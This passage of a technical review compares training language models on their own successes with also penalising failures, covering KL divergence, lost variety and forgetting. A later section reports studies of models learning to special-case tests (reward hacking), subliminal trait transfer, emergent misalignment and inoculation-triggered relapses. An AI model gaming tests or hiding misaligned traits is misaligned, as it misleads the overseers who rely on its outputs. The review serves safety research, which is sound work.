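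These experiments do not directly test filtered imitation. No checker selected the answers to imitate, and a model's own successes are better on average than its unfiltered answers. The rejected answers came from other models, so the results do not show that a model's own failures would work as well.

### Which differences are large enough to trust?

The table summarises the comparisons using average scores in per cent. Each row uses its own set of benchmarks, so scores are comparable only within a row.

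| Study | Model and data | Held equal | Better outputs only | Better and worse outputs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues (RAFT++, GRPO) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Prompts and samples per iteration, tuning effort | 56.1 | 56.3 | +0.2 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | Same | 27.6 | 28.4 | +0.8 |
| Liu and colleagues (filtered imitation, RIFT) | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | Prompts, samples, passes over the data | 25.6 | 37.0 | +11.4 |
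| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | Same | 45.8 | 48.7 | +2.9 |
| | Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | Same | 42.4 | 44.3 | +1.9 |
| | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, NuminaMath | Same | 35.9 | 37.7 | +1.8 |
| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, NuminaMath | Same | 45.4 | 48.8 | +3.4 |
| | Qwen3-1.7B, NuminaMath | Same | 39.0 | 42.9 | +3.9 |
| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Same | 37.9 | 44.0 | +6.1 |
| *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* | Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | Prompts, samples | Lower | Higher | Plot only |
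| Tang and colleagues | Three Qwen-based models | Training prompts | Lower | Higher | Plots only |
| Abdolmaleki and colleagues | Gemma 2B, chat | Prompts, samples per prompt | Slower | Faster | Plots only |
| Geng and colleagues (imitation, DPO) | Llama-3.1-8B, weak pairs | Prompts, response pairs | 56.1 | 64.5 | +8.4 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B, own answers | Prompts | 62.7 | 64.3 | +1.6 |

Every difference favours using the worse outputs, which is unlikely to be pure chance. But in most rows, the researchers were proposing the method that uses those outputs, so they had more reason to tune it well. Xiong and colleagues, who tuned every method and recommend RAFT as a baseline, found the smallest differences.

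Individual differences of less than about two points are too small to trust. On a benchmark of 500 problems, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 1.8 points from the choice of problems alone. Some of this error cancels when two models answer the same problems, but variation between training runs adds to it, and none of these studies measures that variation for its main comparison. The RIFT paper gives standard deviations over three runs, but it elsewhere describes the same scores as averages over three sampled answers, so the three runs probably all used one trained model. RIFT's score on the College Math benchmark is 33.3% in one table and 27.6% in another, for what seems to be the same set-up. Xiong and colleagues left out AIME 2024 because its 30 problems gave noisy results for every method, while RIFT's averages weight it equally with far larger benchmarks.

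The larger differences are probably real, but learning from failures may not explain all of them. The gaps of 11.4 and 6.1 points are measured against a filtered imitation baseline that used a much higher learning rate. In Geng and colleagues' first comparison, 7.8 of the 8.4 points come from the harm done by imitating weak responses, and only 0.6 from improvement over the original model. This is strong evidence against imitating weak responses, but only weak evidence that contrasting them helps much. The earlier results need similar caution, because Setlur and colleagues' eightfold gain required extra samples and most of HIR's lead came from two tasks.

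The evidence also comes from a narrow range of tasks and models. Nine rows give exact scores on mathematics for learning from successes alone and from both successes and failures, and eight of those use Qwen models or models built on them. These models can improve a great deal just by answering in the expected format, which makes it hard to tell what they learned from the failures. TOPR's experiments with Llama suggest that the benefit on stored data is not limited to Qwen, but they also use mathematics. Outside mathematics, the results are mixed. Training on both successes and failures raised Gemma's reward fastest on chat prompts, while on search tasks WAPO did better by not lowering the probability of failures at all.

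## How far does each approach move the model?

Two training runs can reach the same accuracy but change the model by very different amounts. One model may keep most of its ways of solving a problem, while the other settles on a single way or loses unrelated skills. KL divergence from the starting model measures such changes on one scale, and its ideal value for filtered imitation is easy to calculate.

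### The smallest possible move

Let $\pi_0$ be the starting model and $S$ the set of outputs that the checker accepts for a prompt, so that the pass rate $p$ is the total probability of $S$ under $\pi_0$. With unlimited samples from $\pi_0$, filtered imitation aims at the filtered distribution described earlier, with $q^*(y)=\pi_0(y)/p$ for each accepted output and zero for the rest. The log-ratio is therefore the same for every accepted output:

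$$\mathrm{KL}(q^*\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_{y\in S}q^*(y)\ln\frac{q^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}=-\ln p$$

This is 0.69 nats at a pass rate of 0.5, 2.30 at 0.1 and 4.61 at 0.01.

No policy that always succeeds can be closer to the starting model, as Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove by splitting the divergence in two. Take any policy $q$ that puts all its probability on $S$. On that set $\pi_0(y)=p\,q^*(y)$, so

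$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_{y\in S}q(y)\ln\frac{q(y)}{p\,q^*(y)}=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*)-\ln p$$

The first term is never negative, and it is zero only when $q=q^*$.

Suppose the egg problem has a pass rate of 0.25, from two right answers with probabilities 0.15 and 0.10. Filtering raises these to 0.6 and 0.4, at a divergence of 1.39 nats. A policy that always writes the second answer is also always right, but its divergence is $-\ln 0.10=2.30$ nats. The extra 0.92 nats come from the loss of variety. This extra divergence can be far larger for longer texts. If a 200-token solution has an average token probability of about 0.8, a model that writes only that solution has moved about 45 nats, however high the initial pass rate was.

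A policy that still makes some mistakes can stay closer. Raising the pass rate from $p$ to $p'$ requires at least

$$p'\ln\frac{p'}{p}+(1-p')\ln\frac{1-p'}{1-p}$$

Going from 0.1 to 0.9 takes 1.76 nats, and removing the last 10% of failures takes another 0.54.

Learning from failures can also produce $q^*$, if training removes every failure and redistributes its probability among the successes in proportion to the probability they already had. In the ideal case, therefore, both approaches move the model equally far.

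### Why training misses the ideal

Finite sampling is one reason that a model's correct answers become less varied. Suppose each round keeps $K$ successes for a prompt and the policy learns to match them exactly. The probability that two of its correct answers differ is then multiplied, on average, by $1-1/K$ each round. With four kept successes, 6% of the original probability remains after ten rounds. The checker would have accepted the answers that disappeared, but they happened not to be sampled. A real model generalises between similar texts, which can slow this loss or speed it up.

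Small gradient steps also cause drift, even with unlimited fresh samples. If the policy has a separate logit for every output, the average update to the logit of output $y$ is proportional to $\pi(y)(r(y)-J)$, where $J$ is the current pass rate. Successes that are already likely therefore gain more than unlikely ones. In the egg example with a single wrong answer, the first right answer's share of the successful outputs rises from 60% to about 88% by the time the pass rate reaches 99%. By the baseline identity, training on failures gives the same average update and so the same drift.

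Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that policy-gradient training converges to the policy closest to the starting one, among the always-correct policies the model can represent. The proof requires each round of training to fit the filtered distribution exactly, or with errors that quickly shrink to zero. Ordinary gradient steps may not meet that condition, and Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks may violate another of the proof's conditions.

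Training for many passes over stored outputs can also make the policy overfit to them. Kruszewski and colleagues point out this risk for filtered imitation, which normally uses a finite pool of samples from the starting model. Because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt, memorising those samples can change its answers to prompts outside the pool.

### Accuracy and variety on MATH

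In their work on negative reinforcement, Zhu and colleagues measured how much each kind of training reduces the variety of a model's answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 MATH training problems, sampling 8 answers to each of 1,024 prompts per batch. One run updated the model only on successes and another only on failures, and they compared both with GRPO and PPO. They then drew 256 answers to each test problem. The table gives the results in per cent, including those for their own method, W-Reinforce, which gives successes a reward of 0.1 and failures −1.

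| Training | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@256 | AMC23 pass@1 | AMC23 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
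| W-Reinforce | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

Training on failures alone raised MATH accuracy by 12.5 points, although the model never imitated a right answer. It left pass@256, the share of problems with at least one right answer in 256 attempts, unchanged. Training on successes alone raised accuracy by 10.9 points, but the share of problems with no right answer in 256 attempts rose from 3.1% to 8.8%. With four attempts per problem, the untrained model already solves more problems than the successes-only model (83.7% compared with 81.6%).

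The other two benchmarks are small, so most of the evidence comes from the MATH result. On AIME 2025, the successes-only model and the untrained one stay within a point of each other from 8 to 128 attempts, and at 256 they differ by one problem out of 30.

Entropy on the test problems followed the same pattern, staying close to the starting model's when training used only failures and falling quickly when it used only successes. It declined more gradually under GRPO and PPO, with a slight rebound for PPO late in training. The GRPO and PPO runs had a small KL penalty and the other two had none, so a penalty cannot explain why the failures-only model kept its entropy. Zhu and colleagues did not report KL divergence. A model could keep its entropy and still change which answers it gives, so entropy is only indirect evidence of how far each model moved.

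The choice of problems probably favoured training on failures. When a model can write very many different outputs, the earlier variance calculation gives a noise level proportional to the model's accuracy $p$ for training on successes and to $1-p$ for training on failures. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solves about 63% of the MATH test problems before training. If the training problems are about as hard, training on successes is noisier from the start and becomes noisier as accuracy rises, so more of its updates reflect which correct answers the model happened to sample. By the same calculation, training on failures would be noisier on problems that the model usually fails, which the experiment did not cover.

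The failures-only model's performance declined noticeably after hundreds of updates. W-Reinforce did not decline this way, and on MATH it had the best or joint-best score at every number of attempts up to 64. With fresh samples, however, its rewards of 0.1 for successes and −1 for failures are equivalent to rewards of 1 and 0 with a baseline of 0.91, multiplied by 1.1. The average update therefore points in the same direction as in ordinary Reinforce, and any gain must come from noise or from taking several updates per batch. The results include no run with equal weights, so they do not show how much the reweighting helped.

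### Short answers and hidden ability

Training on successes did worse still with Qwen3-4B. This model has a "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. Zhu and colleagues trained and tested it in non-thinking mode, to find out which methods would bring out an ability they knew it had. The untrained model scores 94.5% on MATH in thinking mode. In non-thinking mode, it reached 94.0% after training on failures only and 93.9% after GRPO. Training on successes alone did not improve the model, and it clearly lowered pass@k on MATH and AMC23.

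Zhu and colleagues conclude that imitating successes reinforces whatever style dominates at the start, which here was short answers. The form of the loss may also have contributed. The paper's formulas average each output's loss over its tokens. For successes, this favours short answers, as it did for RAFT++ in the WAPO experiments. For failures, it penalises short wrong answers most, which could encourage longer reasoning. A run with a different length correction would help separate the two explanations.

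### Equal accuracy can hide lost solutions

These findings agree with those of Xiong and colleagues on average accuracy (pass@1), which is what Xiong and colleagues measured. Their successes-only method, RAFT++, came within 0.2 points of GRPO on a similar Qwen model. Here, pass@1 averaged over the three benchmarks in the table is 49.4% for both GRPO and training on successes only. The difference appears only with many attempts, where average pass@256 is 75.7% for successes only, 81.0% for GRPO and 81.2% for the untrained model.

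For example, suppose one model solves each of ten problems 70% of the time, and another always solves seven of them and never the other three. Both have a pass@1 of 70%. With eight attempts per problem, the first model will almost certainly solve all ten, while the second will still solve seven.

For a user who gets one answer, the two models are equally good. The lost solutions matter when a checker can pick the right answer out of many, as with unit tests or formal proofs. They also matter for further training, because filtered imitation learns nothing from a problem that the model has stopped solving. RAFT++ improved more slowly late in training as its entropy fell, which fits this explanation.

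### Training towards an explicit target

If the filtered distribution $q^*$ is the ideal, a developer can train towards it directly. Kruszewski and colleagues do this, and argue that variety is lost because of how training measures the distance to the target. $\mathrm{KL}(q^*\,\|\,\pi)$ is large when the policy $\pi$ gives little probability to outputs that the target includes, so minimising it preserves variety but can leave some probability on bad outputs. The reverse, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q^*)$, is large when $\pi$ gives probability to outputs that the target excludes, and it penalises missing right answers much less.

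Filtered imitation on samples from the starting model minimises the first divergence, apart from error due to the finite number of samples. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ minimises the second, but with $q^*$ replaced by a slightly softened target proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{v(y)/\beta}$, where $v$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. This target approaches $q^*$ as $\beta$ approaches zero. With no penalty, every policy that is always correct earns the same reward, so $q^*$ scores no higher than a policy that always gives the same correct answer.

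Their method, α-DPG, has a setting $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 that moves gradually from the first divergence to the second. It works as follows:

1. Sample several outputs per prompt from the current policy and check them.
2. For each success, calculate the ratio $\rho=q^*(y)/\pi_\theta(y)$, using an estimate of the starting pass rate from the same samples. For a failure, $\rho=0$.
3. Give each output the score $\min(\rho^{\,1-\alpha}-1,\,10)$.
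4. Subtract the average score of the prompt's other outputs, and use the result as the advantage.

Take the egg problem again, partway through training, when the first right answer has crowded out the second:

| Output | Start | Target | Policy now | Score, α = 0 | Score, α = 0.25 | Score, α = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First right answer | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.85 | −0.29 | −0.23 | 0.00 |
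| Second right answer | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.05 | +7.00 | +3.76 | 0.00 |
| Wrong answer | 0.75 | 0 | 0.10 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

With $\alpha$ close to 1, the two correct answers get nearly the same score, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. With $\alpha$ at 0 or 0.25, the rare answer gets a large boost and the common one scores below the policy's average, so training lowers the common answer's probability even though it is correct. Failures get the lowest score in every column, so α-DPG also uses push-down updates.

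The team tested the method on formal proofs in Lean, a language whose software checks proofs automatically. They trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model, for 200 iterations on about 10,000 problems, setting aside 200 for testing. GRPO without a KL penalty had a much higher pass@1 than the starting model, but the starting model caught up by 16 attempts. α-DPG with $\alpha=0.25$ had the highest pass@256 of all the methods and a considerably higher pass@1 than the starting model. With $\alpha$ at 0.995 or more, α-DPG matched the pass@1 of the reinforcement learning methods and usually had a somewhat higher pass@256.

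No setting did best on both measures. GRPO and α-DPG with $\alpha=0.999$ made many problems of medium difficulty easy, but they also made a number of hard problems unsolvable within 256 attempts. With $\alpha=0.25$, fewer problems became easy and only three became unsolvable. GRPO with a strong KL penalty ($\beta=0.1$) also changed the difficulty of fewer problems, but its pass@k curve was lower.

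Kruszewski and colleagues also counted the tactics (proof commands) and earlier theorems used in each proof. Models that used a wider variety tended to have a higher pass@256 and a lower pass@1. On one problem they examined closely, the model trained with GRPO produced 16 identical proofs. The starting model already assigned high probability to the solutions from every trained model, which suggests that training mostly changed how often the model produced solutions it could already produce.

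This evidence comes from one model and one task, and a difference of three problems out of 200 is only 1.5 percentage points. The method also becomes unstable at low values of $\alpha$ without the cap on scores. The comparison includes many reinforcement learning methods but no run that imitates filtered samples from the starting model, although filtered imitation has the same target as α-DPG. It therefore doesn't show whether α-DPG preserves more variety than filtered imitation would.

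### Forgetting other skills

Training on one task can also damage skills that the task does not use, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues compared the forgetting caused by reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, instruction following and programming. They tried dozens of settings for each method to compare models with equal accuracy on the new task. Reinforcement learning, using GRPO without a KL penalty, left the older skills nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning improved performance on the new task but worsened the older skills. Supervised fine-tuning had the same trade-off in larger models, with up to 14 billion parameters.

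This result may not apply to filtered imitation, because the fine-tuning data came from other models, DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for science. The team kept only correct answers, but the trained model might never have written them itself.

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under any training method. Changes in parameters and internal representations predicted forgetting poorly. The best predictor was $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$ on prompts from the new task, which explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small experiment with images and 71% with language models.

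This divergence is the reverse of the one that gives $-\ln p$. It averages over the starting model's outputs, including its failures, and becomes infinite if the new policy never produces those failures. Raising the pass rate from 0.1 to 0.99 takes at least 2.2 nats in the earlier direction and 3.8 in this one. The $-\ln p$ result therefore can't be used to predict forgetting directly. However, the two measures ranked models similarly in the image experiment, where the earlier direction explained 93% of the variation.

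In that experiment, a small network was trained to respond to a handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity, so for a picture of a 4, all five even digits counted as correct. The researchers measured forgetting on pictures of clothing, which the network had also learned to classify. Suppose the network starts with a probability of 0.18 on each even digit. Fine-tuning it to answer "0" for every even number moves it 1.71 nats, while fine-tuning it on its own distribution over the right answers moves it only 0.11. Training on labels drawn in this second way caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did at the same accuracy. Filtered imitation of the starting network would produce the same labels given unlimited samples, so the experiment supports the ideal case of filtered imitation.

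### Are failures or fresh samples responsible?

Reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning in two ways that could limit forgetting: it pushes failures down, and it trains on the current policy's own samples. Shenfeld and colleagues separated them on the science questions with four methods:

| | Successes only | Successes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh samples from the policy | Reinforce with rewards of 1 and 0 | GRPO |
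| Stored answers from other models | Supervised fine-tuning | SimPO |

Reinforce with these rewards is filtered imitation with new samples at every step. SimPO is a variant of DPO without the reference model. Reinforce behaved much like GRPO, and SimPO much like supervised fine-tuning. Reinforce and GRPO, which both use fresh samples, reached a given accuracy with a smaller KL divergence and less forgetting than the other two. This is good evidence that a model does not need to train on failures to stay close to its starting point, though it comes from one task and one small model. Shenfeld and colleagues use it to argue against Lai and colleagues (2025), who had attributed reduced forgetting to negative examples.

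The table covers only stored answers that are both old and written by other models, but filtered imitation often uses stored answers from the model itself. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *Retaining by Doing*. They sampled five answers per prompt from the starting model, kept all the correct ones and trained on them for two passes. They compared this with GRPO and with imitating correct answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a much larger model.

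The three training tasks were instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and Countdown. After training the model on one task, the researchers tested it on the other two, on MATH and on two safety benchmarks. The table shows the average drop in accuracy on these other tasks, in percentage points, with the estimated $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$ on the training task in brackets.

| Model | Training data | After IFEval | After MMLU | After Countdown |
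|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Own stored successes | 6.9 (52.4) | 34.6 (39.3) | 25.3 (796.7) |
| | Larger model's answers | 26.2 (61.1) | 28.9 (48.4) | 24.2 (1254.7) |
| | Fresh samples, GRPO | 1.6 (2.6) | 0.3 (4.1) | −0.6 (70.6) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Own stored successes | 3.0 (25.0) | 14.0 (3.0) | 19.5 (896.1) |
| | Larger model's answers | 6.2 (47.8) | 11.9 (9.2) | 29.5 (846.6) |
| | Fresh samples, GRPO | 0.6 (1.5) | 0.5 (0.4) | 0.9 (34.9) |

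A model trained to imitate its own stored successes forgot far more than one trained with GRPO, and in three of the six cases it forgot more than one trained to imitate the larger model. A single round of filtered imitation can therefore cause forgetting even when the model wrote the data itself.

Large updates were part of the cause. For these small models, the paper gives a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, a hundred times the rate Zhu and colleagues used for reinforcement learning on larger ones. When Chen and colleagues lowered the rate for imitation to $10^{-5}$, the models forgot less but did not reach the same accuracy on the new task, even after ten passes over the data.

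The bracketed figures only partly support the claim that KL divergence predicts forgetting. GRPO has the smallest divergence and the smallest drop in every column. But on MMLU, both models forgot more when trained on their own successes than on the larger model's answers, even though the divergence was smaller. The correlation between divergence and forgetting across all models, methods and tasks was 0.52. It may be this weak partly because the tasks were pooled, since divergences on Countdown are many times larger than on MMLU without correspondingly larger drops. KL divergence seems more useful for comparing runs on one task than for comparing forgetting across tasks.

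### Refreshing the samples

Chen and colleagues next kept the filter and the imitation loss but drew new samples from the current policy at the start of each pass. On IFEval and MMLU, two Qwen models trained this way matched or exceeded the accuracy they had reached by imitating the larger model, with little or no more forgetting than under GRPO. They still trained only on successes, so refreshing the data once per pass had removed most of the forgetting, and doing so is much more efficient than sampling at every step.

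Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. Chen and colleagues also replaced GRPO with Reinforce, keeping the rewards of 1 and 0. The table shows the gain on the training task and, in brackets, the drop on the other tasks, both in percentage points.

| Model | Training task | Reinforce | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | IFEval | 17.8 (7.7) | 18.4 (3.4) |
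| | MMLU | 8.6 (−0.1) | 14.6 (−0.2) |
| | Countdown | 7.5 (−0.8) | 60.4 (−0.5) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | IFEval | 5.7 (2.9) | 17.0 (0.2) |
| | MMLU | 6.4 (−0.6) | 8.4 (0.2) |
| | Countdown | 11.9 (−0.1) | 29.2 (−0.3) |

Chen and colleagues conclude that Reinforce can limit forgetting as well as GRPO does. But Reinforce also learned less in every case, and a model that learns less has less opportunity to forget. The two methods' gains were closest for Llama on IFEval, where Reinforce caused a drop more than twice as large as GRPO's. On MMLU and Countdown, neither method caused any real forgetting, even when GRPO gained 60 points.

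The large gaps in what the models learned also contrast with the results of Xiong and colleagues, who tuned each method separately and found little difference between them. Chen and colleagues list one learning rate per model size, not one per method. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which gives rare successes more weight. A learning rate that suits GRPO may therefore be too low for Reinforce on a task like Countdown, where the model seldom succeeds at first.

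## What changes when failures are misaligned, or labels are unreliable?

A wrong answer to a mathematics problem is usually easy to sample and easy to reject with an answer key, and the error usually affects only that problem. But harmful, deceptive or test-gaming outputs may be so rare that filtering discards almost nothing. They may also pass the checker, and may come from a tendency that shapes the outputs it accepts too.

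### Rare faults

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 samples. In a batch of 1,024 prompts with 8 samples each, filtering discards about 8 of the 8,192 outputs, but those 8 are the only direct examples of the fault. The ideal filtered distribution, which contains no harmful answers, is only 0.001 nats from the starting model. The remaining 8,184 outputs provide very little information about how to reach it, because they represent 99.9% of what the model already produces.

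GRPO concentrates its updates on the rare failures. In a group of eight with one failure, the failure has an advantage of −2.65 and each success has +0.38, while the other thousand or so groups contain only successes and produce no update. The developer still has to generate about 1,000 outputs for each failure, so it is usually more efficient to write prompts that provoke the fault. Failures are common on those prompts, and the trade-offs are closer to those for wrong answers.

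### When accepted outputs share the fault

Because filtering keeps a prompt's accepted outputs in their original proportions, its effect on any trait $T$ of the outputs, such as reasoning about how to game a test, is

$$\text{odds of } T \text{ after} = \text{odds of } T \text{ before}\times\frac{\Pr(\text{accept}\mid T)}{\Pr(\text{accept}\mid\text{not }T)}$$

Filtering makes a trait rarer only if outputs with the trait fail more often than outputs without it. If the trait doesn't affect whether outputs pass, filtering doesn't change how common it is, and if the trait helps outputs pass, filtering makes it more common.

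Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, showed that a model can learn to game tests from examples that never do so. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with several test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass them all only by treating the wrong case as a special exception, which they called a hack. The experiment had three steps:

1. They sampled solutions with a system prompt that told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case them. It did so 28% of the time.
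2. They drew ten samples per problem and kept only honest solutions, using a language model as the judge. They also inspected the data by hand and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed. This left 146 examples.
3. They fine-tuned the model on these examples without the system prompt.

On new problems of the same kind, the fine-tuned model hacked significantly more often than the original. Hacking fell when the system prompt was kept during training.

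The reasoning in the accepted outputs probably caused the higher hack rate. Half of it mentioned the test cases, and 32% stated an intention to pass them. Suppose that test-seeking reasoning leads to a hack half the time and other reasoning never does. If the normal prompt produces test-seeking reasoning in 10% of attempts, the model hacks in 5%. For the altered prompt to give the observed 28%, it must produce such reasoning in 56% of attempts. Filtering out the hacks removes half of those attempts, so 39% of the kept examples still contain test-seeking reasoning. A model that learns to reason this way equally often, and still hacks half the time when it does, will hack in about 19% of attempts.

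A model that fit the data perfectly would never have hacked, since no example ended in a hack. Training must have changed the reasoning more than the final decision. The same data also increased hacking in GPT-4o, but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. In every model, removing the system prompt led to more hacking than keeping it.

The evidence comes from one coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and Azarbal and colleagues did not train on the final programs without the reasoning. They also say this effect is almost certainly not why current leading models game tests. Ordinary filtered imitation avoids this particular problem because it uses the same prompt for sampling and training. STaR's hints and answers repaired with feedback do not avoid it, because both methods change the prompt between sampling and training.

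### Traits with no visible sign

A trait can also pass from one model to another through unrelated data, which Cloud and colleagues (2025) named *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A teacher model receives a system prompt telling it to love cats, then continues sequences of three-digit numbers. A filter removes anything except numbers and separators. A student fine-tuned on what remains may then say that cats are its favourite animal. A preference for cats has no bearing on whether a number sequence passes the filter, so the acceptance ratio is 1 and filtering cannot remove the preference.

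The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The training used a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. When tested with the same prompt, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about preferences. The figure was 13.0% with no system prompt and 0.9% with Qwen's default one, compared with 8.9% before training. The effect also depended on LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters.

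*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traces the trait mainly to a steering vector, a direction that shifts a model's internal activations. Fine-tuning on the numbers teaches the student a similar direction. Undoing the change along that direction removed more than half of the trait-related behaviour. Different models represent the same concept differently, which would explain why transfer usually requires the teacher and student to share a base model. For example, steering OLMo towards a trait made it worse at predicting numbers from a Qwen model with that trait.

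However, transfer does not strictly require a shared base model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) ran many transfers between small models and counted the students whose preference was stronger than every control student's.

| Teacher and student | Share of students above every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
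| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer also occurred in a 160-million-parameter model when all its parameters were trained, which contradicts the claim that LoRA is necessary. On-policy distillation transferred preferences more consistently than imitation and with less training, even though the student wrote all the text itself.

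A model that imitates its own outputs is as similar to its teacher as possible, but it already has the teacher's traits, so the risk is that they will persist or grow. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed seven traits over repeated rounds of training on filtered outputs and found that they mostly weakened or held steady. In the rare runs where a trait grew stronger, the model's writing also got worse. The risk is greater when the data comes from another copy of the model that has an unwanted trait. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found that traits transferred in all eight new tasks it tried, and reports a method that detects and prevents the transfer without harming task performance.

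### How imitating bad outputs can spread

Training a model to imitate failures carries the opposite risk. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also showed misaligned behaviour in unrelated conversations, such as promoting anti-human views. They called this *emergent misalignment*.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, reproduced the effect with insecure code and examples of reward hacking, and also produced it with harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They found no such effect with similar data that lacked the fault, such as popular tastes. They suggest that the model infers a malicious character from the examples and generalises from that.

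Filtered imitation has the same problem if the checker accepts bad outputs, as when insecure code passes its unit tests. Hindsight relabelling avoids it only if the new instruction accounts for what is wrong with the output.

### Asking for the fault during training

*Inoculation prompting* puts an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour in each training example, and leaves it out when people use the model. HIR separates bad outputs in a similar way, but it needs a label for every output, whereas a single inoculation prompt describing the fault can cover a whole dataset.

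Tan and colleagues found that the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" substantially reduced emergent misalignment on all three of their datasets. The models still showed the specific behaviour in the data, such as writing insecure code, perhaps because the prompt described only malice.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested prompts that describe the specific fault. They trained Qwen-2-7B on programs that all hard-coded the answer to a visible test. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model wrote more correct programs after this training than before it. Inoculation also reduced sycophancy in Gemma 2B, toxicity in replies to Reddit posts, and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. Most of these results are averages over at least five training runs, which makes them more reliable than many of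 the comparisons on mathematics.

Tan and colleagues think the instruction works by making the bad output less surprising. Suppose a model gives a bad output a probability of 0.01 normally and 0.6 when the prompt asks for it. Imitating the output raises its logit by 0.99 in the first case but only 0.4 in the second. In four of the five cases that Wichers and colleagues examined, prompts that produced more bad behaviour before training also tended to inoculate better, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90. The exception was Qwen-2-7B, where inoculation worked although none of the prompts produced any hacking beforehand, so surprise cannot be the whole explanation.

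Inoculation may also explain an odd result from Azarbal and colleagues. Training on honest examples without the system prompt that encouraged hacking produced nearly as much hacking as training on only hacks. But they included that prompt when training on the hacks, which probably limited how far the behaviour spread.

The method has several costs:

- Small changes in wording matter. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy far more than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".
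- The developer has to know the fault in advance and find a prompt that produces it. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), prompts often failed to produce the unwanted behaviour, possibly because the model refused.
- In preliminary experiments by Wichers and colleagues, the protection weakened with longer training in two of the four settings.
- Two of their six models became more likely to misbehave on request.

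### Hidden triggers after inoculation

An inoculated model can also misbehave when a prompt resembles the one used in training. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński et al., 2026) tested models trained on data that led them to identify as Hitler. Without inoculation, 11% of answers were misaligned. Training with one inoculation prompt reduced the rate to 2%, but some test prompts raised it to 13%. Restoring the inoculation prompt made the model identify as Hitler 90% of the time. In a model trained with another inoculation prompt, even an instruction to adopt a helpful, honest and harmless character raised misalignment significantly.

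Later work found the same weakness in some models but not all. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) inoculates with an invented token and found that related words such as "quarantine" in the system prompt raised misalignment from 0.21 to as much as 0.51. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) repeated one of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments with Qwen3-32B and found 3 misaligned responses out of 721, close to the low rate they had reported for that model and dataset. The replication used one training run and eight questions.

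*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts bring the behaviour back more strongly when they put the model in an internal state closer to the one the inoculation prompt produces. Developers could use this to choose test prompts. As a possible remedy, *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests restoring the inoculation prompt after training and teaching the model to give its normal, safe responses anyway.

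### Comparisons on safety data

Few experiments on safety data compare imitating good responses alone with also penalising bad ones. Liu, Song and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Extensive Self-Contrast Enables Feedback-Free Language Model Alignment*, using HH-RLHF, a dataset of preferred and rejected responses that includes harmful requests. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 160,000 preferred responses, then trained it further with DPO on 16,000 prompts.

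| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Imitation of preferred responses | 40.0% |
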